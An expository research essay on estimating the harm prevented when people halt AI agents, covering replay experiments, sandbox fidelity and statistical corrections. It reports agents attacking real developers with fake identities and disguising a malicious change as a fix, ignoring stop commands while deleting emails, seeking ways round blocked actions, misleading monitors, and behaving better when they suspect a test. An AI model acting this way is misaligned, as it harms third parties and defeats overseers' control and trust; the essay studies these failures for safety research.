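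Even the ten rescues didn't depend much on the new information. Eight of them also occurred when the software made the extra observation but hid the result from the agent. The extra step alone seems to have changed what the agent did next. A control arm should therefore include the same pause and restart as the intervention, like the placebo in ReplayRCA.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) also separates the effect of help from the effect of trying again, using an experiment that returned failing runs to a checkpoint and tried several kinds of help. When the agent was told which automatic check had failed, 45 percent of the runs recovered, compared with 16 percent when it simply tried again. The help therefore accounted for 29 percentage points of the recovery rate. If someone had halted these runs at the checkpoint instead, 16 percent of them would have been stopped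 unnecessarily.

### Errors that agents correct themselves

Agents also recover when nobody restarts them. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents that operate desktop programs and websites. They found 1,403 errors, 725 of which the agents corrected without help. In one case, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed the mistake and reopened the airline's page. Agents corrected 55 percent of errors in the desktop runs and 33 percent in the web runs. Half of the corrections took at most two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one took 78.

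An overseer who halts an agent at its first error would therefore stop many runs in which the agent was about to correct itself. The number depends on the agent. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64 percent of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 44 percent, so replaying a halted run with a newer model could easily understate the harm prevented.

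These recovery rates can't be applied directly to halted runs, because overseers presumably try to stop the errors that look least likely to resolve themselves. Even when an agent corrected all its errors, it completed the task only 60 percent of the time. And an agent that notices a mistake after sending an email can get back on track but can't unsend it. Duan and colleagues observed agents without testing any interventions, so their figures show how often waiting might work, but not what a particular halt prevented.

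### Executed, validated and estimated outcomes

Some experiments don't run every branch to the end. BLINDSPOT, a safety benchmark by Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), includes a template that makes this explicit. In its example, a user asks an agent to send a confidential financial report to an outside consultant and falsely says that management has approved it. The template saves the state before the agent's decision and lists possible responses, such as allowing the action, asking for approval or blocking it. Each branch gets one of three labels:

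- Executed: the experimenters reran the branch from the saved state.
- Validated: a fixed check of the rules or the state establishes the effect without a full rerun.
- Estimated: the analysis infers the outcome.

Asif and colleagues report the three separately and don't treat an estimated branch as equivalent to an executed one. This is a good rule for halted runs too. If a person had stopped the agent just before it shared the report, the branch to study would be the one where it was allowed to share it. Checking the approval records could validate that sharing the report would have broken the rules, but only executing the branch could show whether the agent would have gone on to send more files.

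Their other results suggest that using a working environment and repeating runs both reveal more prohibited actions. All 13 models they tested did more prohibited things when their actions had lasting effects in a working environment than in a text-only version. For GPT-4o, the share of hostile conversations that ended in a prohibited action rose from 15 percent in the text-only version to 22 percent in the working environment. In a separate test, GPT-4o did something prohibited in 23 percent of the test setups when each ran once, and in 51 percent when each ran ten times. A few continuations can easily miss a possible harm. If the harm occurs in 10 percent of continuations, there is a 59 percent chance that it won't occur in any of five.

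In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replace one step of a failed run and assess whether the run would then succeed. For programming tasks, they run the new code against its tests. For two sets of browsing tasks, a language model estimates whether the changed run would have succeeded. By this measure, they repaired 21.9 percent of the failures in one set and 44.5 percent in the other. A manual check of 30 supposed repairs from each set found some errors, which lowered the rates to 19.9 and 38.4 percent.

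This check covered only runs the judge had called successful. To estimate prevented harm, an analyst would also need to know how often a judge calls a harmful continuation harmless, because that error makes a necessary halt look unnecessary. That error might be the more common one, since a judge that only reads the record can't see what a command would have deleted.

CausalFlow also has no placebo arm. It marks a step as responsible for the failure if any of three replacements leads to success. Suppose trying again works 16 percent of the time, as in the experiment with checkpoints. At least one of three tries would then succeed 41 percent of the time, even if the replacements were no better than the original step. The method is useful for finding possible repairs, but its success rates are weak evidence of what would have happened without those repairs.

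### Honest mistakes in closed worlds

Nearly all the failures in these experiments are honest mistakes. The agents in ReplayRCA overlooked a memo or miscalculated a refund, and nothing suggests that they would behave differently in a replay. An agent that was hiding something might behave differently, especially if it recognized the restored environment as a test. BLINDSPOT comes closer to deliberate harm, but the hostile party is the user, who tries to persuade the agent.

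The environments are also closed, with no colleagues or customers who might respond to the agent. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, point out that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services limit what a replay can compare. These experiments mostly avoid such obstacles by design, so their precision is the best a replay can achieve, and a company should expect less precision in its own systems.

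Finally, ReplayRCA and the recovery study don't start from runs that a worried person had stopped. The researchers chose when to intervene, and in ReplayRCA they selected cases using their knowledge of how each run had ended. The runs that people stop at work may fail much more or much less often than the ones in these samples. The failures in these experiments, such as a wrong refund or an unfinished household task, are also minor, so the experiments provide almost no evidence about rare, severe harms such as the deletion of a company's database.

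## Real agent runs that were stopped or replayed

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well agents could break into simulated networks when it had to stop some that were acting against real people. To see the agents' full abilities, it had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

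In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project. It then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. This behavior began on July 25, but the institute discovered it only on July 28, after an alert about unusual outgoing traffic. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

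Staff ended every run, whether or not its agent had misbehaved, so hidden cues can't have influenced which runs they stopped. If the tasks were similar, an analyst who knew when each run started and ended could use the runs that had already finished to estimate what would have happened in the interrupted ones.

### What the stop prevented

The maintainer had already refused the malicious change before the agent was stopped, so the stop could only prevent what the agent would have done next. The agent showed little sign of giving up. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when another user flagged the change as malicious, the agent replaced it with a new harmful version and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake. According to UK AISI, it also considered continuing under a new identity.

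Suppose the agent would have made five more attempts, and reviewers catch 90 percent of such attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If the first attempt has made reviewers suspicious and they now catch 99 percent, the chance falls to 5 percent. The value of the stop therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the reviewers would have caught, and the institute neither employed nor controlled them.

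A replay would need a model of these people, just as a driving replay needs a model of other road users. Without one, the replay would count harm that a maintainer would have prevented anyway as harm prevented by the institute. If the simulated maintainer never made a mistake, the replay would wrongly show that the stop prevented no harm. The institute judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

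The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. If someone had halted the first agent before it posted the messages, the later runs would have gone differently, but a later halt would have left the messages in place. The institute had to work with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind. Replaying each run separately misses the influence of one run on another, so an analyst would have to restart connected runs together.

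### Replaying the attack

In October the institute published a replay of the most serious run. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) introduces the work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

When a run grows longer than the model can process at once, the software replaces the record with a summary, and the agent continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The agent then continued for up to 50 turns while another language model simulated the results of its commands, so nothing reached the internet. They drew 225 continuations from each of ten models, 25 at each of nine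 levels of clarification. Separately, they asked the models direct questions about the situation.

Mythos 5 kept up the attack in every continuation, even with all 16 clarifications about the target. Yet after only about four, it usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, though Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 cases (95 percent interval, 4 to 30 percent). Across all ten models, 42 percent of continuations kept up the attack, but none of Claude Opus 5.5's did.

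These results are strong evidence of what Mythos 5 tends to do from that point, but they don't measure what the institute prevented by stopping the run. The replay begins before the maintainer refused the change, but the institute stopped the run after the refusal. Preparing for an attack also counted as continuing it. Even the version without clarifications differs from the original, because Järviniemi and colleagues had replaced misleading words such as "persona", which Mythos 5 had used for real people. To estimate prevented harm, a replay would have to start from the original record at the moment of the stop and include a maintainer who was already suspicious.

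When models gave up the attack, they typically didn't undo their earlier actions against the maintainer. Halting a run doesn't undo earlier actions either. For example, it doesn't delete a harmful message that is already public, and any damage the message does later counts toward h(1), the harm that occurs despite the interruption.

### When a model suspects a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also created 100 simulated scenarios that resemble the incident. Each begins with a summary of failed attempts to solve a hacking challenge. The table shows how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often they wrote in their reasoning that the results of their commands were fabricated:

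| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Some of the low attack rates might have been higher under other conditions. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where doing so is easier. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often if those runs had lasted longer.

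A model that suspects a replay isn't real can bias the result in either direction. If it thinks everything is simulated, it may attack because it expects nobody to get hurt, and the replay then overstates the danger. If it recognizes that its own conduct is being tested, it may behave unusually well, which makes the halt look unnecessary.

GPT-6 Astra attacked in about 96 of its 300 runs (32 percent) and stated in about 267 that the results were fabricated. The attacks could include all of the roughly 33 runs without such a statement or none of them, so the overall rate doesn't show how the model behaves when it accepts the results as real. Looking at those 33 runs alone would help, but they may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, a model that investigates its surroundings for longer has more chances to find both a flaw in the simulation and a target. GPT-6 Astra may also suspect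 a test without saying so.

The main concern with Anthropic's newer models is that they behave well because they recognize the test. They attacked less but also recognized the test more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended, in only 2 percent of its runs, but it identified the test's purpose 45 percent of the time when asked afterwards. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

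A model's statement that its surroundings were simulated is not enough reason to dismiss an attack in a replay. During the incident, Mythos 5 also wrote that real people were simulated, often for poor reasons. It took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that a model treated real work as a simulation in 0.76 percent of the company's internal traffic. They recommend counting misbehavior as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. This is sensible when deciding whether a model is dangerous, but estimating prevented harm also requires knowing how often the model would misbehave in real use.

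### Anthropic's replays of its own incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. Nobody intervened in these runs, so they show what an agent did when left alone, unlike most halted runs.

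In one run, an internal research model attacked several outside systems, then recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic restarted the model from just before that point and let it take up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5 percent of the continuations. The original ending was therefore probably lucky. A human halt at the same point would usually have prevented further attacks, even though it would have seemed unnecessary judging by the original run alone.

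Ten actions may be too few to show how long the attacks would have lasted. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, half the runs would still be attacking after about 120 actions, but nearly all would stop eventually. If the model's course is instead fixed early in each run, most runs might never stop by themselves. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The amount of harm prevented depends heavily on the answer, and only longer continuations could provide it.

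Another run resembles an experiment in which someone ignores an agent's request to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task. The command failed because of an error in Anthropic's software, and seven later attempts to give up failed too. The agent went on to break into a third party's machine, collect login details and read one person's private information. If the first request had worked, none of this would have happened, so the harm that stop would have prevented is known without a simulator. This is a single case, but developers could get more evidence from software faults like this if they kept records of failed stop requests.

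In the run where Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, the session timed out while the model was preparing another. Like the institute's shutdown, a time limit stops harmless and dangerous runs alike, so an analyst could replay a random sample of timed-out runs without worrying about hidden cues.

Anthropic also tested reminders as an alternative to stopping this run. It inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90 percent of the replays when the message came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns came in between. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A halt may therefore prevent much more harm than a warning, especially if the agent has many turns left.

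### Which other safeguards would have worked

Anthropic applied its safeguards to the records of three incidents to see whether they would have caught the attacks. The hacking filters on its public models would have blocked all three. Auto mode, the automated check in its coding agent, would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's.

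These shares don't measure prevented harm, because an agent can try something else after a denial, as it could with Zhao and colleagues' gates. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often looked for a way around the block and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack.

Safeguards can also fail together. A monitor that reviews finished runs flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. A person who read the same reasoning might have reached the same conclusion. If two safeguards each miss 10 percent of attacks independently, both miss the same attack 1 percent of the time. If the same text misleads both, that figure can be as high as 10 percent. An analyst who assumes independence would then give too little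 credit to a human who stops the run for another reason, such as the unusual network traffic that alerted the institute.

In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the most serious run in detail, then the other eight in which Mythos 5 exceeded its task. Anthropic and the institute published separate analyses, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested.

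Simulations by Anthropic and the institute suggest that the ranking of models is more reliable than the rates. In the version Anthropic described in September, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent. In the institute's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs and Opus 5 in 1 percent. Anthropic counted more kinds of behavior, including faking an identity, and the model that ran its simulation tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 had the worst rate in both, but an estimate of prevented harm based on Opus 5's rate would be about 30 times higher with Anthropic's figure than with the institute's.

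METR, which evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, agreed to review both sets of incidents. Anthropic's agreement initially covered eight weeks and gave METR access to employees and to records from outside the incident period. This access lets METR choose its own points in the runs to examine. That is valuable because Anthropic and the institute each chose which moments to replay and how to classify the outcomes.

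### Runs begun by another model

Developers often test what a newer model would have done in an old incident by giving it the record of the earlier run and letting it continue. UK AISI also uses this method to study sabotage. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* describes "continuation" tests, in which a model receives a partly sabotaged piece of safety research and has to continue from there. None of the four Claude models in the study began sabotage unprompted, so only these tests could show how a model behaves once sabotage is under way.

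A continuation test covers only part of what determines how often a model causes harm. Let h be a possible history of a run. For model B, the total probability of harm is

P(harm) = Σₕ P_B(h) · P_B(harm | h).

The test estimates the second factor, the chance that B causes harm from a given history, but not the first, the chance that B reaches that situation. If a model continues sabotage in 5 percent of tests but would reach such a situation on its own in only one run in 1,000, it would cause harm this way in one run in 20,000.

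For a halted run, the first factor doesn't matter because the history has already happened. The estimate depends on how the model that wrote that history would have continued, and a different model can be a poor substitute. In replays from the same point, the internal research model itself backed off 5.5 percent of the time, Claude Mythos 5.1 about 14 percent, Mythos 5 less than 1 percent, and the six other models never.

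A model's behavior can also depend on which model's run it takes over. When Anthropic replayed single turns from just before harmful actions, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time in Mythos 5's run but almost never in the internal research model's run. Neither result alone shows whether Opus 5 is safer or more dangerous in general. Anthropic warns that such replays may not be reliable, since the new model inherits actions it didn't choose. It might continue them to stay consistent, or reject them because they look unlike its own work.

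Researchers can distort a replay by editing even the model's own history. Anthropic notes that misbehavior after a restart may partly continue what the model was already doing. This is a drawback when measuring a model's general character, but an analyst replaying a halted run wants to include that effect, because the agent would have had the same history if nobody had stopped it.

### Replayed user conversations

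Most records of AI use come from ordinary conversations, which developers can also replay. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which researchers take recent conversations with an existing model, remove information that identifies the users, and cut each conversation off at a certain point. The unreleased model then writes the next response. The researchers look for new kinds of misbehavior and estimate how common each kind will be. Because the conversations are a representative sample of real use, the method avoids the bias of tests that consist mainly of prompts designed to provoke misbehavior. It should also give the model less reason to suspect that it is being tested.

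After the release, the researchers measure the new model's behavior in real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast. Driving replays lack this check, and it needs much less time. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, a million conversations will contain about 100 cases, and chance will usually change that number by no more than 20 percent. A company with hundreds of millions of users could detect a fairly small error in its forecast within days, at least for misbehavior that is easy to recognize.

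A correct forecast would not show that the same method works for halted agents, because the replay covers a single response, while the harm from an agent may come hundreds of actions later. The earlier part of the conversation also contains the old model's answers and the user's reactions to them, and the new model might have led the user somewhere else if it had been there from the start. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehavior based on simulated deployment in internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. That is closer to the work in which people halt agents, but OpenAI's staff may give an agent different tasks than its customers do, and may watch it more closely.

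## How prevented harm in halted agent runs could be estimated

No one appears to have published an estimate of the harm that people prevent by halting AI agents in real use. OpenAI's simulated deployment comes closest, but it forecasts how often a new model will misbehave rather than what a halted model would have gone on to do. Canale and Soulis label one of their results "net damage prevented", but it measures changes in task success in a simulated back office. Companies' monitoring figures mostly count alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of those came from staff deliberately testing the monitor, and an alert doesn't show what harm would have followed.

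### Cars and agents compared

A company that wanted such an estimate could borrow the logic of driving replays, but the two settings differ in ways that affect almost every step:

| | Takeover of a car | Halted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the replay | A few seconds | Minutes to hours |
| What governs the surroundings | Physics, which engineers know well | Software that differs between companies and changes often |
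| Other parties | Nearby road users, who react within seconds | Colleagues, customers and outside services, which may react days later |
| Sign of harm | Contact, visible at once | A wrong payment, lost file or leaked password that may come to light much later |
| Saved state | Sensor data with gaps | Files and databases that engineers can copy exactly |

Only the last row favors agents. The length of agent runs is probably the biggest problem, because errors accumulate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls (commands to outside software). If a simulator has an independent 99 percent chance of answering each call correctly, it has only a 13 percent chance of getting through 200 calls without an error.

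When harm may be delayed, the analyst has to decide when to end the replay. Anthropic lists a case in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. A replay that ended with the upload would show no damage, since damage occurs only if someone later misuses the token. The analyst would have to estimate how likely that is, and more computing power would not make that estimate more accurate.

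### Rebuilding the agent's surroundings

The best starting point is a full snapshot of the agent's machine, including its disk, memory and running programs. The snapshot preserves details that nobody thought to log, such as a half-finished background job. It doesn't include anything outside the machine, such as a remote database or a colleague's inbox. Engineers have to cut the restored machine off from the internet, because it may hold working passwords and the agent could do the damage that the halt prevented. Canale and Soulis expect their replay method to work with virtual machines but haven't demonstrated it.

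The second option is a sandbox copy of the company's systems. It runs real software on copied data, so a deletion command changes the copy and later commands run on the changed version. It fails where the copy is out of date or lacks a connection that the live system has. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes the work of maintaining a staging environment at the bank Nubank, which uses it to test customer-service agents. Most of the engineering effort went into integration, and the tool definitions, login procedures and simulated customers needed constant adjustment to match the live service. In Nubank's environment, tools that change records return made-up replies. This is enough to screen a new agent for bad behavior, but a replay would also have to show what happened to the records.

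If engineers can't copy a service, they can write a program that imitates it. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested such programs for 14 tools from the workplace app Lark against 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. For each recording, the researchers inferred the real service's state and set the program to match. Programs based on observed behavior produced replies about three times as similar to the real ones as a version based only on documentation, which tended to return generic error messages. Agents often choose their next step based on the exact error they receive, so this difference could change the course of a replay.

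The third option is to have a language model imitate the tools. This takes little preparation and can handle any command, including one that nobody foresaw, but the model may not keep track of what the agent has changed.

Recorded responses rank last when used alone. They are perfectly accurate for the commands they cover and can bring an agent back to the point where a person stopped it, but the log contains no responses to the commands the agent would have issued afterwards. They are most useful alongside the other methods, for example when the agent rereads a file it hasn't changed.

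### How faithful imitated tools and users are

ToolEmu, a test environment from 2024, introduced the idea of using a language model to simulate tools. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), ToolEmu used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools in 144 test cases, and human reviewers judged 68.8 percent of the failures it identified to be real risks. A test took about 15 minutes, while a real sandbox would have taken eight hours. The 68.8 percent figure doesn't measure how many real failures the simulation missed.

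Later results depend heavily on what the researchers measured. In *SynthTools* (2025), a model judge rated 86 percent of simulated tools correct in tests of eight to ten calls each. The judge was right in 97 percent of cases with known answers. But it checked whether replies fitted the tool's description, which is an easier standard to meet than keeping a database consistent.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could predict a system's reply and new state from its current state, a command and the code that carries out the command. The models got the new state right 99 to 100 percent of the time when the command changed nothing, but only 10 to 23 percent of the time when it changed something. With exactly five changes, no model exceeded 4 percent. A single wrong timestamp counted as a failure, and the models ran without extended reasoning, so a different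 setup might produce better results.

The errors were also hard to notice. With at least three changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50 to 64 percent of the cases where they got the state wrong. For example, if an agent deletes a customer table, the imitation might correctly confirm the deletion but leave the table in its record of the database. A later check would then find all the customers still there, and the replay would count the halt as unnecessary.

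A model can simulate tools far more convincingly when it has extra information. The OpenAI researchers tested this on about 120,000 Codex runs by the company's employees. They gave the simulating model the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated ending side by side and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 percent with it; 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. This is good evidence of realism over a single turn, but a convincing ending can still contain more or less harm than the real one would have.

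In their forecasts for ChatGPT, the researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Differences between the simulated and real environments accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was a technical difference in how they generated the responses, which they have since fixed.

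Simulated people are another source of error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with real people, but did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8 percent with one of them. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more information at once and complained less.

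The error can go either way, however. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate ranged from 67 to 76 percent depending only on which model played the customer. With real people in the United States, the agent succeeded 39 percent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time with simulated customers, and 31 percent of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation.

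Whether the replay of a halted run shows too much or too little harm probably depends on the simulated person's role. A simulated customer who immediately gives the right order number removes the confusion that leads to a wrong refund, so the replay shows too little harm. A simulated manager who politely approves everything would let through requests that a real one would refuse, so the replay would show too much. Both studies used customers, so the effect of simulated managers is still a guess.

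### A procedure

An estimate that takes these problems into account could follow seven steps:

1. Draw a random sample from all halts, including those that looked pointless. Incident databases are a poor source, because a halt that prevents all harm leaves no incident to record. *The Law of Stop* (2026) found that people stopped the system in 32 percent of recorded incidents with autonomous agents and 18 percent of those with simpler tools, but these are all cases in which something had already gone wrong. The analyst can include extra halts that came just before a deletion or payment, as long as the final calculation gives them correspondingly less weight.
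2. Fix the counterfactual in writing, including which later safeguards remain and how long each replay lasts. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, show that a definition of harm based only on what actually happened can't identify harmful actions in some situations.
3. Restore the surroundings and check them against the log up to the halt.
4. Run several continuations with the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same settings. Canale and Soulis point out that models served by an outside provider change over time, so a company should replay its halts soon or arrange to keep the old version.
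5. Grade the harm in each continuation, preferably with graders who don't know which endings are real and which are simulated.
6. Subtract the harm that occurred despite the halt or because of it. For example, a database conversion that someone stops halfway may leave records that neither the old program nor the new one can read.
7. Report the halts that nobody could replay as a separate group. Asif and colleagues label a run "Indeterminate" when a technical failure leaves its outcome open. That happened in 2 to 5 percent of runs in their controlled environment, and a company should expect a much larger share.

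When a stop doesn't work at once, the estimate also depends on where the replay starts. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports that the agent in Summer Yue's inbox ignored repeated stop commands from her phone and had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer. A replay from the moment she ended the process would estimate how many further emails she saved. A replay from her first command would also count the emails deleted while the agent ignored her, and so would estimate how many a working stop button would have saved.

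### Grading the harm

A practical measure of harm is the work needed to undo what people can undo, plus the value of what they can't. This combines size and reversibility in one number. An agent in Anthropic's incident log deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store. The harm is a few minutes of work if a colleague still has a copy, but it may be weeks of lost work if nobody does. The engineer can replace the leaked access token in minutes but can't undo any copying that has already taken place.

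*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* points out that a repair is possible only if whatever it depends on still exists. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the backups along with the database, which made the loss of the database much more harmful. The sandbox therefore has to include a copy of the backups, with the same access rights as the real ones. Without backups, every deletion would look permanent, and with backups the agent couldn't reach, every deletion would look repairable.

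A grade also needs to include the time until somebody would have noticed the harm, because some kinds of harm grow with every hour before the repair. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) asked people to compare how well two agents repaired some damage, considering speed and whether the same harm could recur. One person marked an agent down partly because it took a while to delete a tweet.

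METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it tried to hide this. Those scores help readers judge whether an agent is trustworthy, but they don't measure harm, since an agent can lie about something trivial or delete a company's records through an honest mistake.

A program can reliably list what changed in a database, but it is worse at judging how much the changes matter. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the people who played the customers considered 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successes. It therefore makes sense for software to find the changes and for people who know the business to judge how much each one matters.

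### An example with 1,000 halts

Suppose a company halted 1,000 runs last year and can restore 600 of them. It runs one continuation from each, and 12 percent (72) show harm. The company has also tested its sandbox on runs with known outcomes. The sandbox shows harm in 70 percent of the runs that really were harmful (s) and falsely in 5 percent of the harmless ones (f). If p is the true share of harmful runs,

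share that shows harm = s·p + f·(1 − p),

and therefore

p = (share that shows harm − f) / (s − f) = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 10.8 percent.

That is about 65 harms among the 600 runs. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

The corrected total of 65 harms is close to the original 72 only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The sandbox missed about 19 of the 65 and reported about 27 that would not have happened. So 37 percent of the harms it reported were false, although it gave a false alarm in only 5 percent of harmless runs. ToolEmu's 31.2 percent is likewise the share of reported failures that were not confirmed, not the false alarm rate in harmless runs. Using it as f in the formula would give a negative number of harms.

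The company knows nothing about the 400 halts it couldn't replay. They might have prevented no harm or 400 harms, so the worst-case bounds on the total are 65 and 465. The table compares this range with the effect of other uncertainties, taken one at a time. The first three rows are 95 percent intervals for the 600 replayed runs:

| Source of uncertainty | Harms | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with 600 replays | 43–91 | 48 |
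| s, if it comes from 10 harmful runs | 50–121 | 71 |
| f, if it comes from 100 harmless runs | 8–87 | 79 |
| The 400 halts nobody could replay | 65–465 | 400 |

The halts that can't be replayed add about eight times as much uncertainty as chance does. Running a hundred continuations from each of the 600 restored states would not change the range in the last row, but restoring another 200 halts would halve its width. A company with a limited budget should therefore spend it on better snapshots before more replays.

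Applying the 10.8 percent to all 1,000 halts gives 108, but this estimate is unreliable because the halts that are hardest to restore are likely to be those in which the agent was using live outside services, where mistakes may be more harmful. Other records can narrow the range more safely. For example, if access logs show that in 150 of the 400 cases the agent could neither change anything nor send anything out, the upper limit falls to 315.

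The sandbox's error rates are hard to measure. A company could replay runs that nobody halted and compare the results with what really happened. The OpenAI researchers did something similar when they regenerated GPT-5.4's responses with the same model and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real use. But using only unhalted runs introduces survivorship bias, because overseers have already stopped many of the runs that would have ended worst. The remaining runs may contain too few serious harms to show how well the sandbox detects them.

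The example also counts every harm equally and leaves out the harm that halts caused. If halting caused harm in 10 cases, the range becomes 55 to 455. If harms were weighted by severity, one deleted production database among the 400 could outweigh all the harm in the 600.

### Agents that expect oversight

An agent may act differently if it expects somebody to be watching. A replay from the moment of the halt can't detect this, because the agent was under oversight until then.

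Suppose an agent is careless because it relies on human overseers to catch its mistakes. In a year it attempts 100 harmful actions, and the overseers stop 90 of them. Without overseers it would have been more careful and attempted only 40. Replaying the halted runs would give an estimate of 90 prevented harms, but removing the overseers would raise the number of harms only from 10 to 40.

Suppose that an agent behaves well mainly because it expects to get caught. It attempts 20 harmful actions, and the overseers stop 18. Without oversight, it would have attempted 200. Replays would show 18 prevented harms, but oversight actually prevented 198. This is the more dangerous error because it could lead a company to remove a safeguard that works as a deterrent.

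The figures of 90 and 18 show what these particular halts prevented, given what the agent believed at the time, but not what would happen without any oversight. To estimate that, a company has to vary the agent's expectations from the start of a task. It could tell a random half of the agents in a sandbox that someone will review their actions and tell the rest that nobody will. Zhao and colleagues showed with their announced gate that such a message can change how runs end. The comparison works only if the agents believe the message, and an agent that suspects a test may assume that someone is watching whichever message it gets.

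*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that a monitor found GPT-5.2 reasoning about the oversight process in 0.12 percent of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and in 62 to 76 percent of those in two groups of alignment tests. The rate in the simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in ordinary conversations. A replay built from real records is therefore less likely to change the model's expectations than an invented scenario. But these were single chat responses, and the monitor can find only what the model writes in its reasoning. A coding agent whose instructions mention a reviewer may think about oversight much more often.

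### When a company grades its own overseers

The range in the example is wide enough that interested parties can pick the figure that suits them. A safety team that wants more staff can emphasize the 465, and a product team that finds the halts annoying can emphasize the 65. A company that sells an automated overseer also has a reason to prefer the higher figure. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, for instance, cites the denials at Gusto as evidence for the company's check, though a denial doesn't show what the command would have done.

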